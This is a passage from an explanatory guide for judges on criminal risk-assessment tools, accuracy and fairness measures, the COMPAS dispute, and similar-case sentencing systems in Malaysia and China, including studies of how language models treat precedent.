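Her reply is convincing about opinions on tattoos but too broad as a general rule, because a weak correlation across a large group can hide a big difference for a few people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 offenders are addicted to heroin and untreated. Of those 20, 16 (80%) reoffend, compared with 392 (40%) of the other 980, yet the correlation across all 1,000 is only about 0.11. If the addiction is a cause of their reoffending, treating those 20 people could be very worthwhile.

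Karp would have reports describe such problems in words instead of turning them into points, so that judges can still consider them. In one Arizona report from 2012, a man scored 5 out of 8 for "Family and Social Relationships", and the only explanation was that he had separated from his wife and had reportedly received divorce papers in jail. The score suggests a problem more serious than a divorce. Mr A's judge would likewise learn more from "has attended nine of his ten clinic appointments" than from the 0 on his score sheet.

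### When did somebody last assess him?

The correlations above compare different people, so they can't show whether one person's risk falls when his own score does. This matters for Mr A, who scored 10 a few months ago. The 40% arrest rate for people with 6 points may come mostly from people who never scored higher. That rate may be about right for him if he has really changed, but if he entered treatment mainly to impress the court, his risk may be closer to the 70% for people with 10 points.

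Researchers can test this by assessing the same people repeatedly and checking whether recent scores predict better than earlier ones. *Reassessment Improves Prediction of Criminal Recidivism* (Lloyd, Hanson, Richards and colleagues, 2020) reports that they did among 3,421 people on parole in New Zealand. But parole officers see people regularly in the community, while a defendant awaiting sentence may have only one earlier assessment and has an obvious reason to look his best.

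An out-of-date form can also produce a recommendation that is wrong by the tool's own rules. A man with two of the static facts who was out of work and using drugs when police arrested him would score 8. If he has since done what Mr A did, he would now score 4, below the cut-off, but a judge with only the first form would see a recommendation of custody. The old score can also be too low, if he was in work and treatment when the assessor saw him and has since lost both.

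### Questions for the judge

| Question | Mr A |
|---|---|
| When did somebody last assess him, and what has changed since? | After he found work; the judge should check that he still has the job and is still in treatment |
| What is the lowest total he could reach by his own efforts? | 6, so the tool recommends custody whatever he does |
| How many points come from his record, and does the sentencing range already reflect it? | 4 of his 6, and it does |
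| How many points come from his age, and does the law treat youth as lowering blame? | 2 of his 6; the judge should check the local law |
| Which answers depend on the assessor's opinion? | Mainly whether his drug use counts as treated |
| If the sentence requires him to change something, is there evidence that the change reduces reoffending? | The probation service should say what it knows about work and about his treatment programme |
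| May the court lawfully count each fact? | The lawyers should address each of the five in turn |

A total score can hide a fact that the judge would never mention in open court. Karp suggests asking whether the judge would state that fact on the record as a reason for the sentence. Defendants can also challenge the use of some fixed facts, as Loomis did with COMPAS's use of gender. If the court may not count a fact, the assessor should score the person again without it and tell the judge whether the risk label changes.

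## How accurate is the system, and what does a group figure say about one person?

A developer who calls a tool "72% accurate" usually means that 72% of its predictions were right. A figure like that can make a poor tool look good. If 20% of defendants reoffend, a clerk who predicts that nobody will reoffend is right 80% of the time. Slobogin notes that for violent offending, this rule would be wrong only 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the group. But it would never identify anyone dangerous, so a judge needs measures that count each kind of mistake separately.

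### Five measures and an invented court

Suppose 1,000 people come before a court, and 20% will reoffend within two years if released. A tool flags 60% of those who will reoffend as "high risk", and it also flags 25% of those who won't.

| | Will reoffend | Will not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 (true positives, TP) | 200 (false positives, FP) | 320 |
| Not flagged | 80 (false negatives, FN) | 600 (true negatives, TN) | 680 |
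| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The tool is right about 720 people, which makes it "72% accurate" and worse than the clerk. The usual measures describe it better.

| Measure | Formula | In this court | What it tells a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | Reoffenders flagged ÷ all reoffenders = TP / (TP + FN) | 120 / 200 = 60% | How many future reoffenders the tool picks out |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Non-reoffenders flagged ÷ all non-reoffenders = FP / (FP + TN) | 200 / 800 = 25% | How often it flags people who would have stayed out of trouble |
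| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Reoffenders flagged ÷ everyone flagged = TP / (TP + FP) | 120 / 320 = 37.5% | How often the "high risk" label is right |
| AUC | Chance that a random reoffender outscores a random non-reoffender, counting ties as half = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½P(S₁ = S₀) | 0.675 | How well the tool ranks people |
| Calibration | Of people given a predicted risk p, the share who reoffend is p: P(reoffends given p) = p | Unknown, because a bare flag gives no percentage | Whether to take the tool's percentages at face value |

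The positive predictive value is the most useful of these figures to a judge with a flagged defendant in court, because the judge knows that the defendant was flagged but not whether they will reoffend. It is easy to confuse with the true positive rate. Even Slobogin, when he explains how researchers calculate the AUC, describes the true positive rate as the rate at which people designated high risk reoffend, which is the positive predictive value. In this court the true positive rate is 60% and the positive predictive value is 37.5%, so an expert who gives the judge the true positive rate by mistake makes the flag sound much more reliable than it is.

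The AUC is the chance that the tool rates a randomly chosen person who will reoffend as higher risk than a randomly chosen person who won't, with ties counted as half. The chance that it flags only the person who will reoffend is 0.60 × 0.75, or 0.45. The chance that it flags both or neither is also 0.45, and half of that is 0.225. The AUC is therefore 0.675, which is typical of real tools.

Now suppose a second court uses the same tool and 40% of the people who come before it will reoffend. The tool makes errors at the same rates, so it flags 240 of the 400 reoffenders and 150 of the 600 others. The label is now right for 240 of 390 people, or 61.5%. The general formula, with b for the base rate, is:

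PPV = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

The AUC is 0.675 in both courts. The Connecticut Sentencing Commission (2020) values the AUC because researchers can use it to compare tools across places with different base rates. For the same reason, a judge can't learn from it what the label means in a particular courtroom.

A flag is wrong more often when the event it predicts is rare. According to *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021), typically fewer than 1% to 3% of people released before trial are arrested for a violent crime while they wait. If the figure is 2% and the tool's error rates stay the same, it will flag 257 people in 1,000, and only 12 of them (about 5%) will be arrested for violence. Critics say that such low base rates rule out useful prediction, while Desmarais, Monahan and Austin answer that pretrial tools predict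 violent arrests much better than chance. Both can be right, because only 8 of the 743 people without a flag (about 1%) will be arrested for violence, which makes that outcome more than four times as likely for flagged people. But a judge who detains everyone flagged will detain about 20 people who would not have been arrested for violence for each one who would.

The positive predictive value is also an average over everyone with the label. In the figures invented earlier for Mr A's tool, police would arrest 165 of the 300 people with 6, 8 or 10 points, so "high risk" is right 55% of the time. But the rate is only 40% for people with 6 points, the lowest score in the band. Mr A has 6 points, so the judge should ask for the rate at that score.

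### What the validation studies report

Two systematic reviews cover most of the tools mentioned so far. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) examined 11 studies of six tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) examined 36 studies with 597,665 participants. In the studies with more than 500 participants and no author who had helped to develop the tool, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, and those for the LSI-R ranged from 0.58 to 0.69.

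The two ranges overlap heavily, yet the first review calls its results "good to excellent" and the second calls the evidence "poor to moderate". This is partly because Fazel and colleagues also considered how well the researchers had carried out and reported their studies. There is no agreed scale for describing an AUC in words, so the judge should ask the expert for the number.

Fazel and colleagues found that smaller studies, and studies by a tool's own developers, typically reported higher AUCs. For two of the eleven tools, Ohio's ORAS and Britain's OASys, only the developers had published a validation that met the review's criteria, and for two others, including Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment, nobody had. The same caution applies to the review's praise of a tool called OxRec for its AUC of 0.76, because that figure comes from a 2016 paper led by Fazel.

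The review rated 14 of the 16 larger independent studies as having a high risk of bias. A common fault was that researchers could see arrests only within one state, so a person who moved away and reoffended was counted as not having reoffended. The reviewers concede that their rating method comes from medicine and may be too strict for research on crime. More encouragingly for sentencing judges, most studies that collected their data at the presentence stage had AUCs of 0.70 or more.

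The largest gap is in calibration, which only two of the 36 studies reported, both for Static-99, the tool for sexual offences that featured in *Ewert*. Calibration was measured by dividing the predicted number of reoffenders by the actual number, so a perfect result would be 1. One study got 1.90, so the tool predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were. The other got 1.30, but its data were also compatible with no error. In 2026, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still find that very few validation studies report calibration.

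A high AUC doesn't show that a tool's risk percentages are accurate. Suppose a tool gives everyone who will reoffend a risk of 20% and everyone else a risk of 10%. It ranks people perfectly, so its AUC is 1, but both percentages are badly wrong, since the true figures are 100% and 0%. Fazel and colleagues make the same point about cut-offs. If a tool labels people "high risk" at a supposed risk of 50%, the real rate might be 30% or 70%, and the AUC alone would not show which.

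Some tools give no percentages to check. In "structured professional judgment", the tool fixes which facts an assessor considers, but the assessor decides how much they matter and rates the risk "low", "medium" or "high". Fazel and colleagues found that these tools ranked people about as well as point-scoring tools do. Slobogin would bar assessors who use these tools from mentioning probabilities in court, because any figure would be guesswork. He would have them describe the conditions most likely to raise or lower the risk.

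For Mr A, the local audit described earlier would show whether the 40% rate for people with 6 points holds in the court's area, which an AUC cannot show.

### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

Suppose that in one city 20% of people in Group A reoffend and 40% in Group B, and that the tool has the same error rates for both groups. A person who will not reoffend then has a 25% chance of being flagged in either group. Although that seems fair, the flag is right for only 37.5% of flagged people in Group A, compared with 61.5% in Group B. A judge who treats a flag the same way in both groups will therefore lock up people from Group A who are much less likely to reoffend than those locked up from Group B.

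Officials could correct this by raising the cut-off for Group A until the tool flags only 130 of its 1,000 members, 80 of whom reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 130 | 390 |
| Label is right (PPV) | 80 / 130 = 61.5% | 240 / 390 = 61.5% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged (FPR) | 50 / 800 = 6.25% | 150 / 600 = 25% |
| Reoffenders flagged (TPR) | 80 / 200 = 40% | 240 / 400 = 60% |

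The label now means the same thing in both groups, but a member of Group B who would not have reoffended is four times as likely to get it. Better programming can't remove the conflict, because it follows from the arithmetic:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = b / (1 − b) × TPR / FPR

The odds that a flagged person reoffends equal the odds of reoffending in that person's group multiplied by the tool's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. If two groups have different base rates but the same true and false positive rates, the share of flagged people who reoffend (the positive predictive value) must differ between the groups, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

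### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about a risk tool concerns this conflict. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they were arrested again within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as "higher risk". The base rates below are calculated from its counts for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

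| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but labelled higher risk (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but labelled low risk (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
| Labelled higher risk and did reoffend (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Pairs of defendants ranked correctly | 62.3% | 62.5% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled higher risk, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than black ones to be labelled low risk. Defenders of the tool emphasise the last two rows, where the label is about equally reliable, and the ranking about equally good, for both groups. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had reported better ranking in a validation study than ProPublica found, at 67% for black defendants and 69% for white defendants,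 but the gap was similarly small.

Both sides describe the same table correctly. If COMPAS had the same error rates for black defendants as it had for white defendants, its higher-risk label would have been right for about 70% of the black defendants who received it and 59% of the white defendants who did. ProPublica would have had no complaint, but somebody else could have objected that black defendants had to pose a higher risk than white ones to receive the label.

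These base rates count arrests, so heavier policing may have inflated the rate for black defendants. If so, the similar predictive values in the fourth row are less reassuring than they look.

The data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica required two years of follow-up for people who did not reoffend but forgot to apply the same limit to people who did. It therefore kept over 40% more reoffenders than it should have. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But if those error rates stay the same, the positive predictive value falls from 61% to about 52% for all defendants together, so the label was probably wrong for nearly half the people who received it.

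Desmarais, Monahan and Austin say that several studies have shown ProPublica's analysis to be flawed and misleading, and that studies of other pretrial tools do not consistently find the same pattern. Their article grew out of an open letter against abolishing these tools, so they are hardly neutral, but the review of six pretrial tools partly supports them. It found that the tools generally predicted about as well for different racial groups, though in three comparisons they predicted notably less well for defendants of colour.

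Which kind of fairness matters depends on who is deciding. A court choosing a tool should examine the false positive rates closely, because those errors harm people who would never have reoffended. A judge deciding one case can't change those rates, and needs to know how often the label is right for people like the defendant. In Broward County, that differed more by sex than by race. Of women rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who assumed the label meant the same for a woman as for a man would have overestimated her risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

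A court could check its own tool by copying the design of *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race* (Hamilton, 2021), which examined the Public Safety Assessment with data on more than 200,000 defendants. Hamilton chose one site in Illinois where most defendants were black and another in Kentucky where most were white. She asked separately whether the tool put more black defendants in the higher-risk groups, whether a score predicted the same outcome for both races, and whether accuracy and error rates differed. A court that asks only the first question can't tell whether a racial gap in scores comes from bias in the tool or from a difference in base rates.

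### Is a group rate evidence about Mr A?

Mr A's lawyer might object that the 40% figure describes other people. Some American judges have agreed with similar arguments. Slobogin quotes Justice Coyne of the Minnesota Supreme Court, who in a 1994 dissent called "statistics concerning the violent behavior of others irrelevant". Courts in Virginia, Tennessee and Indiana have excluded evidence of group risk because it was not "individualized" or "particularized".

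The objection has some moral force, since a court is supposed to judge the person in front of it. But Slobogin replies that nearly all expert knowledge is about other people. A psychiatrist who describes the usual symptoms of schizophrenia learned them from other patients, and a psychologist who explains why eyewitnesses make mistakes relies on experiments with strangers. If courts excluded all such evidence, judges would fall back on their own untested generalisations.

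Slobogin and two colleagues call this "framework" evidence, as opposed to "diagnostic" evidence about what one person has done or is doing. "Mr A has attended nine of his ten clinic appointments" is diagnostic. But to conclude from it that he is less likely to burgle another shop, the judge has to assume something about how people who attend their appointments behave. A prosecutor who says "he has done it twice and will do it again" is also generalising, but without giving a rate that the defence can check.

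The United States Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Diaz v. United States* (2024). Diaz had driven across the border with methamphetamine in her car, and the prosecution had to prove that she knew it was there. A federal agent testified that most drug couriers know they are carrying drugs. Rule 704(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars an expert in a criminal case from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had a mental state the crime requires. The court held 6–3 that an opinion about "most people" in a group is not an opinion about the defendant, so the rule did not exclude the agent's testimony.

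Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, saw no difference between telling a jury that most couriers know they are carrying drugs and telling it that Diaz knew. He also asked how the evidence could be relevant if it was not about her. Slobogin thinks the majority was right. He argues that only Diaz could know what she knew, but other people can in principle find out what most couriers know, and that fact affects how likely it is that she knew. He is less sure how the agent learned it, which is a fair worry, since couriers who are caught have an obvious reason to deny knowing. Researchers can at least count the arrests that a risk score is based on.

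*Diaz* interprets a rule about mental states, and Mr A has already been convicted, so the case doesn't decide whether a judge may rely on his score. According to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, both the concurrence and the dissent pointed out that the majority had not considered whether other rules might exclude such evidence. The decision can also help defendants, who may now call experts to say that people in their position usually lack the guilty knowledge.

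Slobogin seems right that a group rate is evidence about Mr A, just as a drug's success rate is evidence about how a patient will respond. But his reply doesn't settle which group to use. Mr A belongs with people who scored 6 points, with young burglars, and with people whose scores fell from 10 to 6 after an arrest, and each group may have a different rate. "Individualized" makes most sense as a demand for the closest group that researchers have studied properly, together with any reliable information about him that isn't already in the score.

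### What a confidence interval adds

Suppose the 40% rate comes from a study of 100 people who scored 6 points, and police arrested 40 of them. By chance, another 100 people with the same score might have produced 35 arrests or 46. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the rate could be because of this variation. Researchers calculate it with a method that would capture the group's true rate in about 95 of every 100 such studies. Here the interval runs from about 31% to 50%.

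The interval is a range for the group's average risk, not for Mr A's own. If researchers studied 10,000 people and police arrested 4,000 of them, the interval would shrink to between 39% and 41%. The judge would then know the group's rate almost exactly but still not know whether Mr A was one of the 40 in every 100 who were arrested. The interval also doesn't account for bad records or a sample of people unlike him.

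Choosing a group more like the person usually widens the interval. Suppose 25 of the 100 people had exactly the same three facts against them as Mr A, and police arrested 7 of those 25. Their rate is 28%, which sounds better for him, but the interval runs from about 14% to 48%. That overlaps so much with the interval for everyone with 6 points that neither his lawyer nor the prosecution can claim the study shows whether people like him are safer than that wider group.

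The interval is most useful when the law sets a threshold. Slobogin separates the level of risk that justifies confinement from the standard of proof, which is how sure the court must be that the risk reaches that level. If the threshold were 35%, the group's estimated rate of 40% would exceed it, but the interval of 31% to 50% would include rates below it. A judge who needed clear and convincing evidence would have good reason to find that the threshold had not been proved. If the study had included 10,000 people, the same 40% would be much stronger evidence.

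Slobogin quotes the psychologists David Cooke and Christine Michie, who wrote in 2010 that predictions of offending "cannot be achieved, with any degree of confidence, in the individual case". This is a good reason to stop an expert from saying that Mr A will reoffend, but a weaker reason to ignore the rate of reoffending among people like him, because a legal test based on risk does not require certainty. A judge would surely want to know whether 5 or 40 out of every 100 people like Mr A are arrested again, even though neither figure shows what he will do.

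### Why a proposed judgment has no error rate

All of these measures depend on a later event that shows whether the prediction was right, such as whether police arrest Mr A within two years. If a language model proposes 18 months in prison or the dismissal of an appeal, no later event shows whether the proposal was legally correct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concentrate on risk tools in their review, and one reason they give is that the legal correctness of an opinion is "intrinsically difficult to measure".

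Developers can still produce a percentage by comparing a system's outputs with judges' decisions, but this measures agreement with the judges. If judges got 10 of 100 old cases wrong, a system that copied every decision would score 100% and repeat all ten mistakes, while a system that got every case right would score 90%. A company's claim that its product is "90% accurate" on past judgments could therefore describe a system that corrects the judges' ten errors or one that repeats them and adds ten more.

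Other measures of accuracy also have problems. Appeal courts correct some mistakes, but only in cases that somebody appeals, and they often let a sentence stand if it falls within a reasonable range. A panel of experts could mark the outputs, but they will disagree in hard cases, as the judges did in the split appeals that Suttle and Lillis used. There may be no single right answer for a sentence or an award for pain.

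Human judges have no such error rate either, so the lack of one doesn't show that a model's proposal is worse than a judge's. But without an error rate, nobody can justify relying on the proposal by citing its accuracy, as they could with a well-tested risk score. Slobogin makes a related argument about blame, that researchers can test predictions of risk against what happens but cannot measure how much punishment somebody deserves.

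Some parts of a draft have right answers, so someone can count how often a system cites a case that doesn't exist, misquotes a statute, gets a date wrong or adds up a sentence incorrectly. A judge who is offered a draft in Mr A's case could reasonably ask the court's technology staff for those rates, measured on the court's own documents. Even a system that made none of these errors could still propose the wrong sentence, so the judge would still have to decide whether 18 months is right.

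## Is the proposed outcome consistent with precedent?

A judge deciding whether 18 months is right for Mr A will want to know what other courts have done. A precedent is an earlier decision that a court must follow, or may rely on, in a later case. A recommendation can be consistent with precedent by matching the pattern of past outcomes, or by following the rules and reasons that bind the court.

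Suppose that 80 of the last 100 burglars with records like Mr A's went to prison for between 15 and 21 months. A proposed sentence of 18 months fits that pattern. Suppose also that the appeal court ruled last month that judges must consider a community sentence for any burglar who is doing well in drug treatment. All 100 sentences came before that ruling, so software that copies them will repeat the practice the appeal court has just corrected. A community sentence would depart from the pattern but could still be legally correct.

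The pattern matters most when the rules leave a choice. If the law allows 12 to 24 months, a sentence of 23 months is lawful, but Mr A could fairly complain if burglars like him got 14 months in another courtroom. The judge should first work out what the rules require, then use the pattern to help choose among the sentences they permit.

### How a similar-case system finds a sentence

Somebody first has to turn each past case into a list of features, such as the offence, the value stolen and the number of earlier convictions. A clerk may type these in, or software may extract them from the text of judgments, but a fact that isn't recorded can't affect the match.

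The system then calculates how far each past case is from the present one. One common measure is the weighted Euclidean distance, which Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, used to compare bail cases in Texas. Here x and y are the values of a feature in the two cases, and w is the weight the designers gave it:

distance = √(w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)² + …)

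The designers must also put the features on a common scale, or a gap of 20 years in age would far outweigh a difference of one conviction. In the invented example below, a gap of 40 years in age, a gap of five convictions and a difference in treatment each count as 1.

| | Mr A | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 24 | 26 | 44 |
| Earlier convictions | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| In drug treatment | Yes | No | Yes |
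| Sentence | To be decided | 18 months | Community sentence |
| Distance from Mr A, all weights 1 | | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Distance from Mr A, age and convictions weighted 4 | | 1.00 | 1.08 |

If the designers weight the factors equally, Mr A's closest match is a case that ended in a community sentence. If they give age and convictions four times the weight of treatment, his closest match is a case that ended in prison. If they leave treatment out, Case 1 looks almost identical to his. How much treatment should matter at sentencing is a legal question, but here the designers have answered it by choosing a weight.

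Finally, the system summarises the closest cases. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Mohd Nizam, 2021) describes a design by the legal scholar Vincent Chiao that would show the judge a predicted sentence and the range of sentences within one standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the average. Suppose the ten closest cases to Mr A's ended in prison terms of 8, 10, 12, 12, 14, 16, 18, 18, 20 and 42 months. The average is 17 months and the range is about 8 to 26. Without the 42-month case, the average is about 14 months and the range is about 10 to 18. A judge who reads that case might find that the burglar carried a knife, so the system should list the cases as well as the range.

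The archive may also lack the cases that matter most. If 60 of 100 burglars like Mr A got community sentences but the archive contains only prison terms, the system will propose prison every time. Published judgments can be unrepresentative too. *Rethinking China's emerging case law system* (Xu, 2025) reports estimates that China's public database of judgments covered up to 70% of cases in certain years or regions. From about 2021, the share dropped below 10% in some areas of law, such as suits against government bodies.

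### The sentencing system in Sabah and Sarawak

A magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, Sabah, was the first to use the Malaysian program mentioned earlier, in February 2020. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026), courts in Peninsular Malaysia began introducing a version of it in July 2021. Judges there enter facts such as the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and record, and, in drug cases, the quantity of drugs. The software recommends a sentencing range based on sentences in Sabah and Sarawak. A magistrate in Kuala Lumpur who follows the range is therefore consistent with courts in Sabah and Sarawak, which may sentence differently from courts in Kuala Lumpur.

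The institute describes three cases in which the courts disclosed what the system had proposed:

| Case | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Denis v. Public Prosecutor* (2020): 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months, which the High Court reduced |
| *Public Prosecutor v. Adrian Kheung Peng Yin* (2021): causing hurt | Fine of RM800 to RM1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 |
| *Sukerdi bin Damit v. PDRM Sandakan* (2025): 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months, which the High Court upheld |

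The system proposed 10 months in both drugs cases, though one man had seven times as much methamphetamine as the other. Differences in the men's records or other circumstances may justify this, but a judge would need to see the matched cases to find out.

The appeals give little guidance on the system itself. The High Court did not explain why it reduced the sentence in *Denis*. In *Sukerdi*, it said that the magistrate had "correctly applied the relevant principles of sentencing" and taken every relevant consideration into account. The court was right to test whether the magistrate followed the rules, but its finding does not show whether the proposed 10 months came from comparable cases.

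*Denis* also shows why an archive needs to record appeals. If it includes the magistrate's 12-month sentence but not the High Court's reduction, the system will compare later defendants with a sentence that a higher court has rejected. The archive's age matters too. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the magistrate in *Denis* explained that the system would analyse cases from 2014 to 2019. A judge using it now should ask whether anyone has added later cases.

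Some of the inputs are hard to justify. Liew's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* lists employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals. "Past acquittals" may be a mistake for "past convictions", since an acquittal should not lengthen a later sentence. The judge should ask whether the law allows each input to count, as with the facts in a risk score.

Members of the committee responsible for the system told Mohd Nizam that they had identified in advance the factors parties most often raise in drugs cases. Judges may depart from the proposal when something else matters. Malaysia's Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh, gave the examples of a repeat thief in court for the eleventh time and a person who steals to feed a hungry baby (Malay Mail, 2025). A fact as rare as the hungry baby could decide the case, even though it won't be among the most common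 factors.

The Chief Justice also said that judges are "not bound by the suggestions made by the AI". Hamid Ismail, the defence lawyer in *Denis*, worries that a new magistrate may still feel bound. He told MalaysiaNow (2022) that the system "acts like a senior judge". Unlike a senior judge's ruling, which can bind a magistrate, an average of past sentences has no legal authority, even if senior judges imposed some of those sentences.

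Following the proposals can also make the pattern look better supported than it is. If 50 magistrates each impose the 10 months that the system suggests, and a clerk archives their sentences, the next search will find 50 more cases at 10 months, even though the magistrates did not arrive at that figure independently.

### China's required search for similar cases

China requires judges to search for similar cases in some circumstances but lets them decide what to do with most of the results. Under guidance from the Supreme People's Court that took effect on 31 July 2020, a judge must search when the legal rule is unclear or unsettled, when the case will go before a meeting of specialised judges or the court's adjudication committee, or when a court president or division head asks for a search. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2020), the judge in charge is responsible for the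 accuracy of the results.

The judge searches four groups of cases in order and may stop after finding a match:

1. Guiding Cases, which the Supreme People's Court selects and edits.
2. Other model cases and judgments from the Supreme People's Court.
3. Reference cases and judgments from the province's high court.
4. Judgments from the next higher court and from the judge's own court.

Judges must "consult and follow" (Xu's translation) a relevant Guiding Case unless it conflicts with newer law. They may consider the other cases. This ranking improves on a simple measure of distance because it reflects which court decided a case as well as how closely the facts match.

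The duty is weaker in practice. Xu examined more than 10,000 judgments, mostly from 2019 to 2021. Courts are supposed to respond in their reasons whenever a party cites a Guiding Case, but in nearly two-thirds of judgments they did not. When parties submitted other similar cases or asked for a search, the court appeared to ignore them 85% of the time. Xu found no appeal court that had explicitly overturned a decision for failing to follow a Guiding Case, though some had sent cases back because the judge had not searched. Judges usually put the search results in an internal part of the file that the parties cannot see, so a judge may have searched even if the judgment doesn't mention it.

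The outcome of a case can depend on one detail, such as the type of health condition an injured person already had. In the most cited Guiding Case, No. 24, a car hit an elderly pedestrian on a crossing. Her osteoporosis contributed 25% to her injuries, but the insurer still had to pay in full. Later judges have treated osteoporosis as a normal part of ageing, unlike diseases such as heart conditions or dementia. Some have cut compensation for people with such diseases by as much as 80% to 90%, depending on how serious the disease was and how much it contributed to the harm. Software that records only whether a person had an existing condition would treat all these people as similar.

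Some Chinese judges also use the search to find facts. One looked up the usual daily compensation for the loss of a lorry in that city, to save the parties the cost of proving it. That seems sensible for a small sum, but a rate from an earlier case may be out of date, and a finding of fact about one lorry does not set a legal rule for others.

China's rules on AI in courts mostly concern who makes the decision. In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court set out the principle that AI may only assist in trials, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). The court's 2026 work report repeats this principle, according to *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (2026) on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor. In September 2026, the court issued 24 provisions on disputes involving AI, some of which cover the use of AI in judicial proceedings,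 according to IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. A judge who makes the final decision, as these rules require, can still rely on a precedent that doesn't match the case.

### How consistent are the past decisions?

Past decisions can guide a judge only if they follow a pattern. Manchanda and colleagues tested for one in 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, and a bond secured by money. They granted personal bonds in 17.5% of cases.

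The researchers looked for simple rules that could predict each magistrate's decisions. About 18% of the decisions did not fit any good simple rule. The researchers read the records of 100 of these and found errors on forms, charges in other counties, or details that the data left out. In two family assault cases with the same charges, the magistrate granted a personal bond only in the less violent one. After the researchers removed the decisions that fit no rule, a short decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

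The magistrates followed different rules. When the researchers matched similar cases, magistrates agreed with their own earlier decision 76% of the time, but with another magistrate's decision only about 55% of the time. For defendants aged 24 or under, the rules that fitted two of the magistrates' decisions produced different results in 94% of cases.

The paper calls 55% close to random guessing, which would be true if both outcomes were equally common. But two magistrates who each granted bonds at random in 17.5% of cases would agree about 71% of the time. The 55% figure is probably lower because magistrates granted bonds at very different rates, or because of how the researchers selected cases. The matched cases may also have differed in ways the data did not show, as the two assaults did. The gap between 76% and 55% is better evidence than either number alone, because the same imperfect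 matching produced both.

An average can hide this kind of disagreement. If half the judges in Mr A's region give burglars like him 6 months and the other half give them 24, a similar-case system may propose 15 months, which none of them would have chosen. The judge should ask how the sentences were distributed and how many judges imposed them. Past decisions may also contain bias that a system would copy. For 12 of the 21 magistrates, race was among the fifteen most important variables in the model. This is a good reason to investigate before treating those magistrates' decisions as a standard, though it doesn't prove that they discriminated.

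### Models that follow precedent more strictly than judges

A language model has no archive of matched cases to show the judge, so researchers have tested how it responds to precedent by varying the case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, repeating an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

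Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had responded in the same way, while the judges had been swayed by sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried different instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a "formalist" judge, meaning one who applies legal rules strictly.

Best of AI's *AI Judges Follow The Law, Human Judges Follow Their Hearts, Study Reveals* (2025), a summary of a Forbes article, reports that GPT-4o followed precedent over 90% of the time and the students 85%, and that sympathy influenced the judges 65% of the time. These second-hand figures need caution. If each judge read one version, only about eight judges read each, and comparing such small groups cannot show how often sympathy swayed an individual judge.

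People disagree about what the result shows about judges. A Washington Post piece, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that it shows either their "manifest fallibility" or their "superior wisdom". On the first view, a defendant's likeability is irrelevant to whether a lower court got the law right, and the same law should apply to every defendant, appealing or not. On the second, judges notice when a rule would produce an unjust result, and precedents improve because some judges decline to apply them mechanically. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran conclude that AI should support human judges rather than replicate everything they do.

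The right view depends on whether the law allows the judge to consider the fact that arouses sympathy. In the war crimes appeal, how sympathetic the defendant seemed should probably not have mattered, and the model's response looks better than the judges'. At Mr A's sentencing, his addiction and his efforts to recover may be legal grounds for leniency. If so, a model that ignored them would fail to apply the law, even if it closely followed the sentences in earlier cases.

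A court also cannot assume that other models are as strict as GPT-4o was in this experiment. In the 2026 tests described earlier, Sadhu and colleagues found that models often kept the same verdict when the legal authority changed. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead models to very different conclusions about the ordinary meaning of legal texts, and that their answers had only a weak to moderate correlation with people's judgments. A model might therefore follow a precedent about "buildings" but give different answers on whether a market stall is a building, depending on how the question is formatted.

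### Checking the authorities

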